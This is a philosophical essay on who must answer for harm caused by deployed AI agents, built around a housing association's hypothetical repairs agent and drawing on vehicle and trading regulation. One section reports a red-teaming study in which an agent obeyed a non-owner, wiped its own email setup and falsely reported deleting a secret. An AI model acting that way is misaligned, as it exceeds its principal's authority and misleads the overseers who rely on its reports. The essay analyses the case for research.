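Some laws for particular industries specify more precisely who must watch. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, on the condition that each has a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle may propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor checks the data and decides. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving system when it signals the need, assess signals about the equipment's condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that someone performs these tasks.

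Most of the German supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle signals, so she does not have to watch a screen continuously. This suits what psychologists have found about human vigilance, but it depends on the vehicle detecting its own difficulties. Uber's car in Tempe detected the emergency too late for a German supervisor to have responded to its signal. In such a case, the explanation would have to come from the manufacturer and the keeper.

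Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the monitoring role to an organisation. For journeys without a "user in charge" (a person in the vehicle who could take over), the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. This division resembles the one between deployer and provider, and a company like Waymo would need to fill both roles.

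The operator holds the licence, so it cannot treat a missed alarm as purely its employee's failure. The Act also makes it an offence for an operator to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require, so the operator must be able to account for its monitoring as well as carry it out. Much of the detail depends on regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

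### Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated systems for longer than most other regulators. The failure at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012 is a clear example of how monitoring duties shape what a firm has to justify. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order against the firm.

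Knight used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. To prepare for a new trading programme, it had to install new code on its eight servers. The code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

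When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, the software made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had received warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Its main tool for monitoring positions had no automatic alarms and relied on people watching it. Once the trading had started, engineers tried to repair the software while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October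 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC found that Knight had corrected that problem without considering what it showed about its controls in general.

Nobody at Knight intended the trades, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone did. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, and to review them regularly. Although a technician had made the slip, the rule meant that the firm had to explain why nothing compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in, why no financial limit stopped the trading, and why its staff lacked adequate guidance on responding to such an incident. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The order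 named no individual as a defendant, whereas prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only the safety driver.

The words "reasonably designed" left Knight a possible defence, since a firm with good controls could suffer a freak loss and still justify what it had done. Knight would have struggled to argue this because 97 messages had gone unread.

The EU's later rules for trading firms, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, address several of these failures. Whenever a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk-control function must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time. The independent staff must be able to challenge the trader. Automatic alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange.

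These duties are much stricter than Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets no time limit for noticing a problem. They are workable partly because software recognises an unusual number of trades more easily than a dangerous message from a tenant. At the rate Knight was losing money, stopping after five minutes would have limited its loss to roughly $50 million instead of $460 million. But cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades already made, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert.

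## Answering for what was not intended

A rule required Knight Capital to have controls, so the SEC could make the firm explain trades that nobody there intended. The housing association may not have to follow any such rule, and its staff can truthfully say that nobody meant to leave a boiler leaking carbon monoxide. Holding them answerable anyway requires an argument that connects this result to something they did on purpose.

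### One act under several descriptions

Anscombe (1957) points out in *Intention* that the same action can have many descriptions, and that a person may know what she is doing under some of them but not others. University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* retells the example of a man sawing a plank. He knows that he is sawing, but he may not know that the plank is oak, that it belongs to somebody else, or that his saw is squeaking. "Sawing somebody else's plank" is a true description of what he is doing whether he knows it or not. If someone asks him why he is sawing somebody else's plank, he can reply that he didn't know he was, and Anscombe concludes from this reply that he was not doing it intentionally under that description.

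Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping, and asked why he is pumping, he says that he is filling the supply. Each answer describes the same act by a further aim. If he wants the people in the house dead, the next answer is that he is poisoning them. But if he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, Anscombe holds that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. Few people would think much better of him for that, so the lack of an intention is a weak defence on its own.

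The association can answer the same questions. It ran the agent to close duplicate reports, which would clear the backlog and give staff time for urgent repairs. "Leaving a dangerous boiler unrepaired" may also be a true description of what it did, but nobody there would have given that as a reason for doing anything. The association is in a better position than the man at the pump because it did not know about the danger.

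Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies this idea to everyone who helps produce an AI system's behaviour, from those who choose what it optimises to those who deploy and use it. Hilbert asks under what description each party's conduct was intentional. The software company intentionally built a classifier that would sometimes be wrong, and the association intentionally let it close reports that nobody had read.

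Hilbert also quotes Anscombe's remark that people cannot pretend not to intend the means they take to their ends. The association intended to close reports, because that was its means of clearing the backlog. The unrepaired boiler was not a means to anything, since the backlog would have shrunk just as fast if an engineer had fixed it. Tracing intentions therefore leads back to the association without showing that it intended the harm. Hilbert fills this gap with foreseeability. A party can be liable if its intentional decisions made this category of harm a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular case.

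The association would probably meet that condition. If the agent wrongly closes three boiler reports in a hundred, and 200 reports arrive in a year, the chance of no wrong closures is about 0.2%. The association did not choose which tenant would suffer, but it accepted an error rate that made at least one wrong closure almost certain. Accepting that risk is a good basis for liability, but it would not cover a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

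### From the act to its result

The argument that the association has to answer even for what it could not foresee runs as follows:

1. The association did something intentionally when it set an agent to clear the backlog by closing reports.
2. In doing so, it also left a dangerous boiler unrepaired.
3. People have to answer for what they did under any description that they had reason to avoid, even if they did not know that the description applied.
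4. A landlord has strong reason not to leave a dangerous boiler unrepaired.
5. So the association has to answer for leaving the boiler unrepaired.

The reason lies in the landlord's role. Duff claims that people answer even for what they did unknowingly, and he works up to this from easier cases. A man who pulls off a difficult fraud through luck answers for defrauding his victim, not merely for trying. Someone who harms another person recklessly or negligently answers for the harm as well as the carelessness, which is why "Look what you have done!" is a natural way to accuse her.

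If someone takes a *reasonable* risk with a neighbour's property and damages it, she will justify having taken the risk, but in doing so she concedes that she has to answer for it. Duff sees no reason why she should answer for the risk but not for the damage. Finally, he holds that someone who does damage inadvertently and without negligence must also answer for it, though she does not necessarily deserve blame.

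Many people would not extend answerability to that last case. University of Notre Dame takes the more usual view that one has to ask whether a person knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what she was doing. Duff applies that condition only to blame.

He also raises an objection to his own argument. Someone who says "I couldn't have known it would break" is not discussing her reasons for breaking it, so perhaps, like the burglary suspect with an alibi, she is only answering a charge. Duff replies that she did break it, and that she had a reason not to, whether or not she knew of it. If the association's director had learned about the boiler, she would have discovered a reason to send an engineer that had existed since the leak began. People who apologize for accidental damage often explain it as an unintended side of something they did on purpose.

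This shows that the reason existed, but it is less clear that anyone must answer for failing to act on a reason they couldn't have known about. Their only honest reply may be "I didn't know". Someone who steps on a cable hidden under a rug can answer fully in one sentence, but the association would have to explain what it had set the agent to do and what it had done to detect mistakes. Making the association answer is therefore worthwhile even if it turns out to have an excellent excuse.

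### Which descriptions count

Any act has many true descriptions. By running the agent, the association also warmed a server room and gave the software company another customer. It would be absurd to demand an answer for all of this, so Duff limits the actions people answer for to those they intended and those they had reason not to do. The man with the squeaking saw doesn't have to answer for making a squeaky noise in an empty workshop, but he does if a baby is asleep next door, because he then has a reason not to make it.

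Duff mentions a broader alternative, on which someone is responsible for anything she could properly have to answer for if it ever needed explaining. The association would then be responsible even for warming the server room, though nobody would have cause to ask about it. Duff prefers to tie responsibility to the reasons that actually existed, and accepts that people would still have a great deal to answer for. If the agent wrongly closes a report about a dripping tap, the association has to answer for that too. This need not be demanding, since an apology and a new appointment may be enough.

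A harder problem is that there are almost as many reasons as descriptions. By choosing one company's software, the association disappointed a rival supplier. It arguably had some slight reason not to disappoint anyone, but it hardly owes the rival a justification. Roles help by identifying which reasons concern a landlord, such as the danger of a faulty boiler, and who may ask about them.

### "The system did it"

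The association might accept all of this and still deny that it left the boiler unrepaired, arguing that the agent closed the reports. Whether this reply works depends on how far the description of an act can stretch to include its results. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this stretching the "accordion effect", and Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, put the principle more simply as "an agent causes what his actions cause". Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats Feinberg's example of Peter, who opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can describe what Peter did as opening the door, startling Paul or killing him.

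Davidson holds that the description of an act can expand to include its later effects, while the act itself stays the same. In one of his examples, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing more to do, even though the king is still alive. Similarly, the association may have finished acting on the day an employee switched the agent on. The absence of everyone at the association on holiday when the boiler reports came in would be no defence.

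Feinberg thought the effect required a suitable verb. It does not cover a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident, because English has no verb "to accident" somebody. Fockner explains this odd restriction by pointing out that Feinberg started from sentences such as "Peter killed Paul" and worked back to the causal claims implicit in them. The restriction matters little in the housing case, because the tenant can ask about the association's part in her poisoning even if it sounds strange to say that the association poisoned her.

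According to a principle associated with the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, we normally don't trace a result back past another person's free and deliberate act. If a manager talks a clerk into shredding a tenant's letter, the manager has persuaded the clerk but has not shredded the letter. Feinberg criticised this principle, but if it is correct and the agent freely chose to close the boiler reports, the association did not close them.

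Today's agents probably do not choose freely in this sense. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the law currently treats AI as software or property, with no mind that could be guilty. Krook is concerned with agents that hire people online for physical jobs, since these people may not know they are helping with a crime. Under the innocent agent principle, their liability probably depends on what they know. Under the same principle, somebody who has an unsuspecting courier deliver a poisoned cake counts as the poisoner, because the courier did not freely choose to poison anyone. Likewise, an AI agent that makes no free choices would not prevent the person who used it from counting as the one who did the harm.

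The innocent agent principle would not make the association guilty, however, because it requires someone behind the agent to have had the criminal intention. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, so perhaps nobody had that intention. Krook concludes that this leaves a responsibility gap in criminal law. The argument about descriptions avoids this gap because it only requires the association to have acted intentionally under *some* description, and "clearing the backlog" is enough. A freak coincidence, such as lightning corrupting one record on one disk, might still stop us from extending the description to include the result. But misclassifying a message is an ordinary fault in software that classifies messages.

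### When the charge is failing to prevent

Suppose an agent really could choose freely, like the aircraft Sparrow imagined. The association could then truthfully say that it did not close the reports, but the tenant could change her complaint from "You closed my report" to "You let it be closed". She would say the same if a malicious clerk had closed it. The clerk's free choice would not excuse the association, because it hired him, gave him access to the reports and was supposed to supervise his work.

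A deployer who emphasises its agent's independence therefore only replaces one question with another, because the more independent the agent is, the more reason there is to ask who was watching it. But this change makes the tenant's case depend more heavily on the landlord's role. On Duff's account, a person fails to prevent something only if they had reason to prevent it, so the dozens of people who could have warned the tenant if they had happened to visit her flat have nothing to answer for.

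The change also makes ignorance matter more. Duff holds that what people know can limit their duties, and so indirectly limit what they answer for later. He illustrates this with the parable of the good Samaritan, who helps a man whom robbers have left injured by the road. The Samaritan had reason to help because he came across the man, but he had no duty to search the roads for people in need. A traveller on another road who never knew about the man had no duty to help him, and so needed no excuse for not helping.

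A monitoring duty is a duty to look for problems, so the association is not in that traveller's position, even if it did not know about the boiler. If landlords had no such duty, the association could say that it had no duty to repair a boiler it did not know about, and so had nothing to answer for. A lifeguard who says that she never saw the drowning swimmer still has to explain where she was looking. Not knowing may explain why no engineer came, but the association still has to explain why it didn't know.

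The excuse can still succeed if an overseer read a sensible sample of closed reports every morning and these particular ones were not in it. But the association has to describe its monitoring to make that excuse, so pleading ignorance is little help to a deployer that hardly monitored its system.

A deployer's duty to monitor an agent may depend on knowing that the agent is there. Suppose an employee connected the agent to the repairs inbox without telling anyone. The association might then have had no duty to read the agent's closures, although a landlord should probably know what software handles its tenants' messages. Most deployers cannot use this defence, because they chose the agent and know that it is running.

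### Answering only for one's judgements

Smith would reject the claim that people answer for what they did under descriptions they did not know about, because in *Deep Responsibility* she holds that people answer only for what it makes sense to ask them to justify. Suppose a guest puts a cup down on a shelf, and the shelf collapses because of hidden rot and breaks her host's china. If the host asks "Why did you break my china?", the guest can only point to the rot. On Smith's test, she answers at most for where she put the cup. Duff would say that she answers for the china too, but has an excuse.

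T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in 1998, when he tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgements about reasons. Shoemaker agrees that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgements, but thinks they can be responsible for other things too. For example, somebody may have racist feelings even though she judges that nothing supports them. Shoemaker would say that she is not answerable for these feelings, because they do not rest on her judgement, but that she is still responsible for them in another sense. On his view, a deployer could likewise be responsible for something without being answerable for it.

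A failure to check is a difficult case for these philosophers because usually nobody decided not to check. Smith's partial solution is that what people overlook can show what they consider important. Her example, from a 2005 article, is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Suppose the association spotted a £40 error in the software company's invoice within a day but went a year without wondering what happened to closed gas reports. This pattern suggests what the association considered important, and it makes sense to ask for a justification.

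This explanation does not cover every lapse. An overseer may care deeply about the tenants, read carefully for two hours, and then miss the message about the boiler. Research on vigilance suggests that this happens to conscientious people too, so her lapse may not reflect any judgement of hers. Greenberg raises a related difficulty in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, arguing that neither H. L. A. Hart nor Joseph Raz explains why negligent conduct reflects badly on the person. If the overseer's lapse reveals nothing about her, Smith's approach implies that she is not answerable for it.

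Duff's approach seems closer to what the overseer herself would probably think. If the tenant asked her about the message, she would say that she was sorry and that she had been reading for two hours, rather than that she had nothing to explain. A defender of Smith could say that this answer is a kindness the tenant could not have demanded. The example doesn't settle the dispute, but the association is answerable under either view, because its decision to have one person read reports for two hours without a break reflects a judgement about how much care the reports needed.

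On Duff's approach, therefore, the tenant can ask "Why did you leave my boiler unrepaired?", while on Smith's she should ask "Why did you let an agent close gas reports that nobody had read?" Smith's question is more precise and will probably get a more useful answer. But at first the tenant knows only that she is ill and that no engineer came. If she had to identify the faulty judgement before anyone owed her an answer, the association could avoid answering by keeping its arrangements secret. She needs to be able to start from the harm, and Duff's approach has the practical advantage of allowing this, even if Smith is right about what responsibility is.

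### The deleted mail server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a real case that tests both approaches. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail in a live laboratory setting. One of them asked an agent over which he had no authority to delete an email containing a secret. The agent ended up wiping its email system, which had taken a long time to set up. The agent's owner, the researcher who had configured it, knew nothing about this beforehand. He responded, "You broke my toy", and had to reinstall the system by hand.

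Shapira and colleagues say in their discussion that the agent deleted the owner's "entire mail server". According to their detailed account, however, the agent deleted only its local email setup. The mailbox held by the email provider survived, and so did the secret that the agent had reported deleting.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted control of its machine, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, but suggest that agents can produce outcomes that no single human can reasonably claim responsibility for.

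The case looks less hopeless when we consider how each person's actions can be described, because different people can answer for different things. The researcher who made the request had approved the reset, so her action was intentional under the description "resetting the owner's email". If the agent made no free choice, her action can also be described as causing the loss of the email system. The owner intentionally ran an agent that could send email and control its own machine. His action can also be described as leaving his email system exposed to anyone who wrote to the agent, which he had reason to avoid. The researcher's free choice may mean that he did not delete anything himself, but he still failed to prevent the deletion.

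He also has a good justification. The study existed to find such weaknesses, the participants had agreed to look for them, and the agents ran on isolated machines. A business could not offer this justification. Suppose someone who was not a tenant asked the housing association's agent to wipe the repairs mailbox, and it deleted every tenant's messages. The tenants could ask why the agent took instructions from strangers. "We never imagined that it would" would be a poor reply if the association had never sent the agent a test request from an outside address.

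A judgement-based view gives much the same result for an association that ran no tests. If it never wondered who could give its agent orders, this probably reflects how little it cared about the tenants' messages. The two views differ if the association tested the agent thoroughly and the agent refused every improper request in the tests but obeyed one months later. This could easily happen. In the study, one weakness came to light only after several researchers had tried and failed to exploit it. Under Smith's test, the association would then have to answer only for its decision to trust the tests. Under Duff's view, it would still have to answer to the tenants for the lost messages, though it would have a strong excuse.

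The agent's false report is as troubling as the deletion. The owner found out that the secret still existed only by looking in the mailbox himself. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him. If the man's purchases do not match the shopping list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they do not match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. An agent's instructions are like the shopping list, and its report is like the detective's list. A deployer that relies on the agent's own reports has no independent record of what the agent did, so "The agent told us it was done" is a weak excuse for not knowing.

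## Whether a deployer who did nothing wrong must still answer

Suppose the housing association does everything it should. It bars the agent from closing gas reports, and its overseer reads a sensible sample of closures every morning and catches the test messages that colleagues plant. On Monday a tenant reports a dripping tap, and the agent books a plumber for Thursday. On Tuesday she writes, "It's happened again." The agent closes this message as a duplicate, as a careful clerk might have done. But she means her boiler has cut out, which she has never mentioned before, and on Wednesday carbon monoxide from the boiler poisons her. If the message had stayed open, somebody would have rung her on Tuesday afternoon.

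The association has an excellent defence against blame. It is less clear whether the association owes her any defence, or can simply tell her that this was bad luck and not its concern.

### Causing a harm one had to guard against

According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a person is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- She caused the harm.
- She had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

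Neither condition requires intention, foresight or fault, so a deployer may have met her obligation and still have to answer. Meeting both conditions is enough to make her answerable, but she might also become answerable in other ways.

Kiener's main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who hits and kills a child although he has done nothing wrong. Williams was interested in "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of having been the one who did it, while Kiener asks what the driver owes. Both conditions hold, because the driver caused the death and everyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can demand that he explain what he did, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in the death. He may need only a sentence or two to do so. Kiener (2025) later built a book around the case, with strict answerability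 as its central idea.

The association seems to be in the driver's position, because it ran the agent that closed the message and, as a landlord, it has to guard against boilers poisoning tenants.

Kiener credits Duff with the idea that moral answerability can be strict, but Kiener's second condition is narrower than Duff's. Duff holds people answerable for anything they had reason not to do, which could include disappointing a rival software supplier. A landlord has no obligation to guard against that, so under Kiener's test the association does not have to answer for it.

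Strict answerability differs from strict liability mainly in how it treats precautions. Under strict liability, a court can convict people or make them pay for what they did, whatever their state of mind and even if they prove they took every possible care. Someone who is strictly answerable can give that proof as her answer, and it may clear her of blame. The association's test records would be irrelevant if the law made it pay for every poisoning, but they are much of what the tenant wants to see when she asks it to explain itself.

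### Why the obligation outlasts the precautions

Most philosophers do not recognise this as a genuine kind of responsibility, so Kiener needs an argument for it. The argument starts from a claim of John Gardner's about reasons. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today and does not do it, the reason "does not evaporate", even if something more important came up. It becomes a reason for the next-best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them in another way, or at least apologising. Applied to the lorry driver, the argument runs roughly like this:

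1. The driver had an obligation to guard against running people over.
2. He took every reasonable precaution, but the precautions did not achieve their aim.
3. When people fall short of what a reason favours, the reason survives as a reason to do the next-best thing.
4. The next-best thing includes not dismissing the child's death as mere bad luck, which would show disrespect and harm the parents further.
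5. Answering to the parents is a central way of avoiding that disrespect.
6. So he has to answer to them.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes and says that it is not a knockdown argument.

The inference from the second step to the third is the weakest. Gardner was discussing people who did not do what they had reason to do, but the driver took all the care his obligation demanded. Kiener acknowledges this and relies on the difference between what the driver was trying to achieve and what happened. It might be simpler to say that the driver also had a reason not to kill the child, and that no amount of care satisfied that reason once she was dead. The association likewise had a reason to send an engineer but sent nobody.

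The fourth step is convincing, since a driver who shrugged would be callous. But this shows only that he must respond somehow, and Kiener's explanation of why is not the only one. The philosopher David Enoch thinks the driver is not responsible at the time of the accident but ought to *take* responsibility afterwards, which explains about equally well why shrugging is wrong. Kiener's explanation has the advantage that the parents can demand an answer straight away, while on Enoch's they could complain only that the driver had failed to volunteer one.

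### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker explicitly denies that the lorry driver is answerable. Baum and colleagues report his objection that people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation itself. The driver had no such opportunity, because nothing warned him that a child was about to run out. Likewise, the association had no warning that "It's happened again" was about a boiler.

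Kiener accepts that answerability for a harm requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, but counts earlier opportunities, such as the chance to take precautions. A driver who checks his brakes before setting off is already responding to the reasons against hitting people, since those reasons are why he checks. So anyone with an obligation to guard against a type of harm has had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if the particular harm was unforeseeable.

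Shoemaker could answer that the driver made good use of this earlier chance. The parents may then ask him about his brakes, but it doesn't follow that he has to answer for the death. This seems right. Kiener's reply answers an objection to strict answerability, but the case for strict answerability still depends on the reason that still applies after the accident.

The reply is stronger for deployers than for drivers, because a driver makes many of his decisions on the road, whereas a deployer has nearly all its influence over any one closure before the message arrives, through what it bought, tested and prohibited. If only opportunities at the moment of harm counted, the more a deployer delegated, the less it would have to answer for. The reply would also sensibly exclude an agent that an employee had secretly connected to the inbox that morning.

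### When a harm has several causes

The lorry case involves only one driver, but harm from an AI system usually has several human causes. Kiener considers the possibilities using two invented people, neither of whom is at fault: Carol, who develops software for a self-driving vehicle, and Dan, who owns or operates it.

- *Two sufficient causes*: an anomaly in Carol's software makes the vehicle accelerate, and so do Dan's settings. Either would have caused the crash alone.
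- *Joint causes*: Carol's software speeds up in clear conditions but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for them. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The vehicle skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone.
- *An unused backup*: Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up. If they hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done so.

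Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash if each did enough to cause it alone or if they caused it together. If Carol's system was only an unused backup, Dan alone must answer. The association therefore can't avoid answering by saying that a clerk would also have closed the tenant's message, because no clerk closed it.

Kiener, like the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which each extra person leaves smaller slices for the rest. Dan's involvement gives Carol no excuse, so she is fully but not solely responsible. Sara Bernstein, by contrast, argues that people are responsible only for the proportion of an outcome that they cause. Kiener replies that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two assassins' bullets kill a man only in combination, his death can't be divided into halves for each assassin to answer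 for.

The size of a contribution may still affect how strong someone's obligation to answer is and whom people should approach first, but theories of causation differ on how to measure it. If causing means transferring energy, each of the two assassins contributes less when it takes both bullets to kill the victim than when either bullet alone would be fatal. If causing means making a difference, each contributes more when both bullets are needed, because removing either one would have saved the victim. Removing one of two fatal bullets would not.

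### An overseer who only failed to step in

In one version, Dan is supposed to monitor the vehicle, but his contribution to the crash is his choice of settings. Kiener never tests the account on someone who merely fails to intervene, and sets the problem of omissions aside in a note.

This case is the most important one for monitoring duties. Rafaela Vasquez failed to brake Uber's car before it hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but she did not steer it towards Herzberg. An account on which Vasquez did not have to answer for the death would be very hard to accept.

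Whether she caused it depends on the theory. On the first theory she caused nothing, because she transferred no energy to anyone. The association caused nothing either, since the gas came from the boiler and the agent only stopped a message from reaching someone who would have acted on it. The difference-making theory counts both of them as causes. But if two assassins each fire a fatal bullet, neither makes a difference, and Kiener wants both to count as causes, so a simple version of this theory is also inadequate.

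A broader test might work, one that counts something as a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the harm and would not have been enough without it. Each fatal bullet then counts as a cause, and so do the closed message and the failure to brake. So does the silence of every neighbour who could have warned the tenant, but the neighbours had no obligation to look after her boiler, so Kiener's second condition excludes them. For omissions, then, who must answer depends almost entirely on who had a duty to monitor. Kiener notes that without the causal condition, even more people would be responsible.

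Who must answer therefore depends on exactly what the duty covers. If the overseer's job was to read every closed report, she must answer for missing the tenant's message, even if she missed it through no fault of her own. If her job was to read a random tenth of the reports and this message was not among them, her duty did not cover it, and the tenant should seek an answer from whoever decided that a tenth was enough.

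### Too many people to ask

Because even a small contribution can make someone responsible, Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. After a fatal crash involving a driverless vehicle, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users might all have to answer. Each has obligations specific to their role, and Kiener assumes that they all share a general obligation to guard against the normal risks of the activity. If minor contributors, such as someone who spent one afternoon labelling data, have no such general obligation, far fewer people would have to answer.

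In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) lists those who might be responsible for the Tempe crash: the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the State of Arizona. Besides these "many hands", Coeckelbergh points to "many things", such as sensors and programs, each with its own makers and history. Some of the people involved may also have an interest in misrepresenting what they contributed.

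Kiener sees a dilemma when many people are answerable. In practice nobody can make them all answer, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The objection to singling out a few seems too strong. It would be unjust to punish one person for what thirty did, but a question has to go to somebody first, and the answer often shows whom to ask next. Baum and colleagues likewise see the order in which to ask people as a tractable problem.

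The tenant should normally start with the association, especially because it can use its contract to get information that the supplier would never give her. The association should also answer as an organisation before it has its overseer explain. Otherwise that one employee may in practice have to answer alone, even though many people are responsible.

One objection is that the gap was always about blame, and that having many people answer for an outcome does not make any of them blameworthy. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it, which is why nobody finds a gap in the movements of the planets. Once people reliably answer to one another, it is unclear why anyone must also be to blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. This is persuasive in the case of the message that the agent took to be about the tap, because nobody deserves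 blame for closing the tap. But the tenant may also need money, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should compensate her.

### The housing case in four versions

Baum and colleagues describe four "constellations" of responsibility for a single human principal, which apply to the association with a little stretching.

| Constellation | In the housing case | Who answers, according to Baum and colleagues |
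|---|---|---|
| The instructions are reasonable, but harm occurs anyway | The agent takes "It's happened again" to be about the tap | The association, without blame |
| Someone is negligent in writing the instructions, inspecting the results or revising the instructions | The association gave no thought to gas, or nobody read the closed reports | The association, which may deserve blame |
| The system's design fails | The association barred the agent from closing messages about illness, but the software missed "the boiler makes everyone sleepy" | The software company |
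| Several agents or several principals are involved | The association's agent passes a report to a heating contractor's agent, and neither books a visit | Left for later work |

Under Kiener's test, a design failure does not release the association from answering, because it ran the agent and had to guard against this type of harm. It therefore owes the tenant an answer in each of the first three cases, though what it can truthfully say differs from case to case.

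Whether a deployer has anything to answer for depends partly on luck, which is somewhat uncomfortable. Another association with identical instructions and an equally good overseer may never receive an ambiguous message, and so have no poisoning to answer for. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework redistributes moral luck without removing it, but they deny that it turns bad luck into fault. The unfairness seems tolerable because the unlucky association only has to give an account of its precautions, and the lucky one could have given the same account.

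### Who may ask, and what a deployer can reply

Baum and colleagues follow Kiener in analysing standing as a *power* in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense, an ability to change what somebody else is obliged to do. By asking, the tenant obliges the association to reply, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent closed her message.

Coeckelbergh calls people in the tenant's position "responsibility patients" and argues that AI systems should be explainable for their sake as well as the operator's. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and holds that people may have to justify themselves to everyone their actions affect or could affect. Others may also demand a justification on an affected person's behalf, which matters when the victim is dead or, like the tenant, seriously ill. Her sister or a tenants' union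 could then ask for her. On Buddeberg's view, the neighbours can also reasonably ask how the agent will treat them, because it reads their messages too, but they probably can't ask for details of the tenant's illness.

The replies that Baum and colleagues list fit neatly with Kiener's two conditions:

- *Denial* rejects the causal condition: "The agent passed your message on, and an engineer called the same day."
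- *Exemption* rejects the obligation: "The gas came from a camping stove that you lit indoors, which a landlord does not have to guard against."
- *Justification* and *excuse*, as Duff distinguishes them, accept both conditions. The association might justify itself by saying, "Closing repeat messages gets engineers to emergencies sooner, and we kept the risk low", or excuse itself by saying, "Our instruction was a poor one, but the supplier's test results gave us no reason to suspect it."
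- *Acknowledgement or apology* remains when nothing else is available: "We should have read these messages, and we didn't."

Buddeberg warns that an overseer who cannot understand how a system reached a result cannot justify that result, and can at best explain the intentions behind using the system. This is a serious limitation if the overseer is supposed to approve each decision. It matters less for the association's answer to the tenant, because that answer concerns the association's own intentions and precautions.

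### Whether "we did our best" is worth demanding

After the misread message, the association can truthfully say that it did its best and is sorry. Kiener thinks the lorry driver owes the parents the same kind of reply even if they already know he took care, because they are entitled to hear it from him. By replying, he assures them that he meant no harm and that he shares their view of how much the child's life mattered.

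An organisation can't give quite the same assurance. The driver's words matter partly because he will have to live with what happened, whereas the association may send a letter that nobody there remembers a month later. If the words were valuable only for the feeling behind them, the tenant would lose little by throwing the letter away.

But she can also check the association's claim that it did its best, by asking how it tested the agent, how many closures the overseer read and what has changed since. A deployer that expects these questions after any serious harm, even one it regards as pure bad luck, has a reason to keep good records. If only deployers at fault had to answer, each would have a reason to say it was not at fault and explain nothing further.

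The reply also becomes less credible each time a deployer uses it. The lorry driver will probably never have another such accident, but an agent that closes 400 reports a day may well receive another "It's happened again" within weeks. The association now knows what those words can mean, so if it changes nothing and the same thing happens to a second tenant, it can no longer compare itself to the driver.

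### Volunteering to answer

In earlier work, Kiener argued that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for harm from AI by declaring that they are. The strongest objection was that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply that, under strict answerability, the responsibility already exists. The declaration then permits others to hold the person who made it answerable, so starting with that person is no longer arbitrary.

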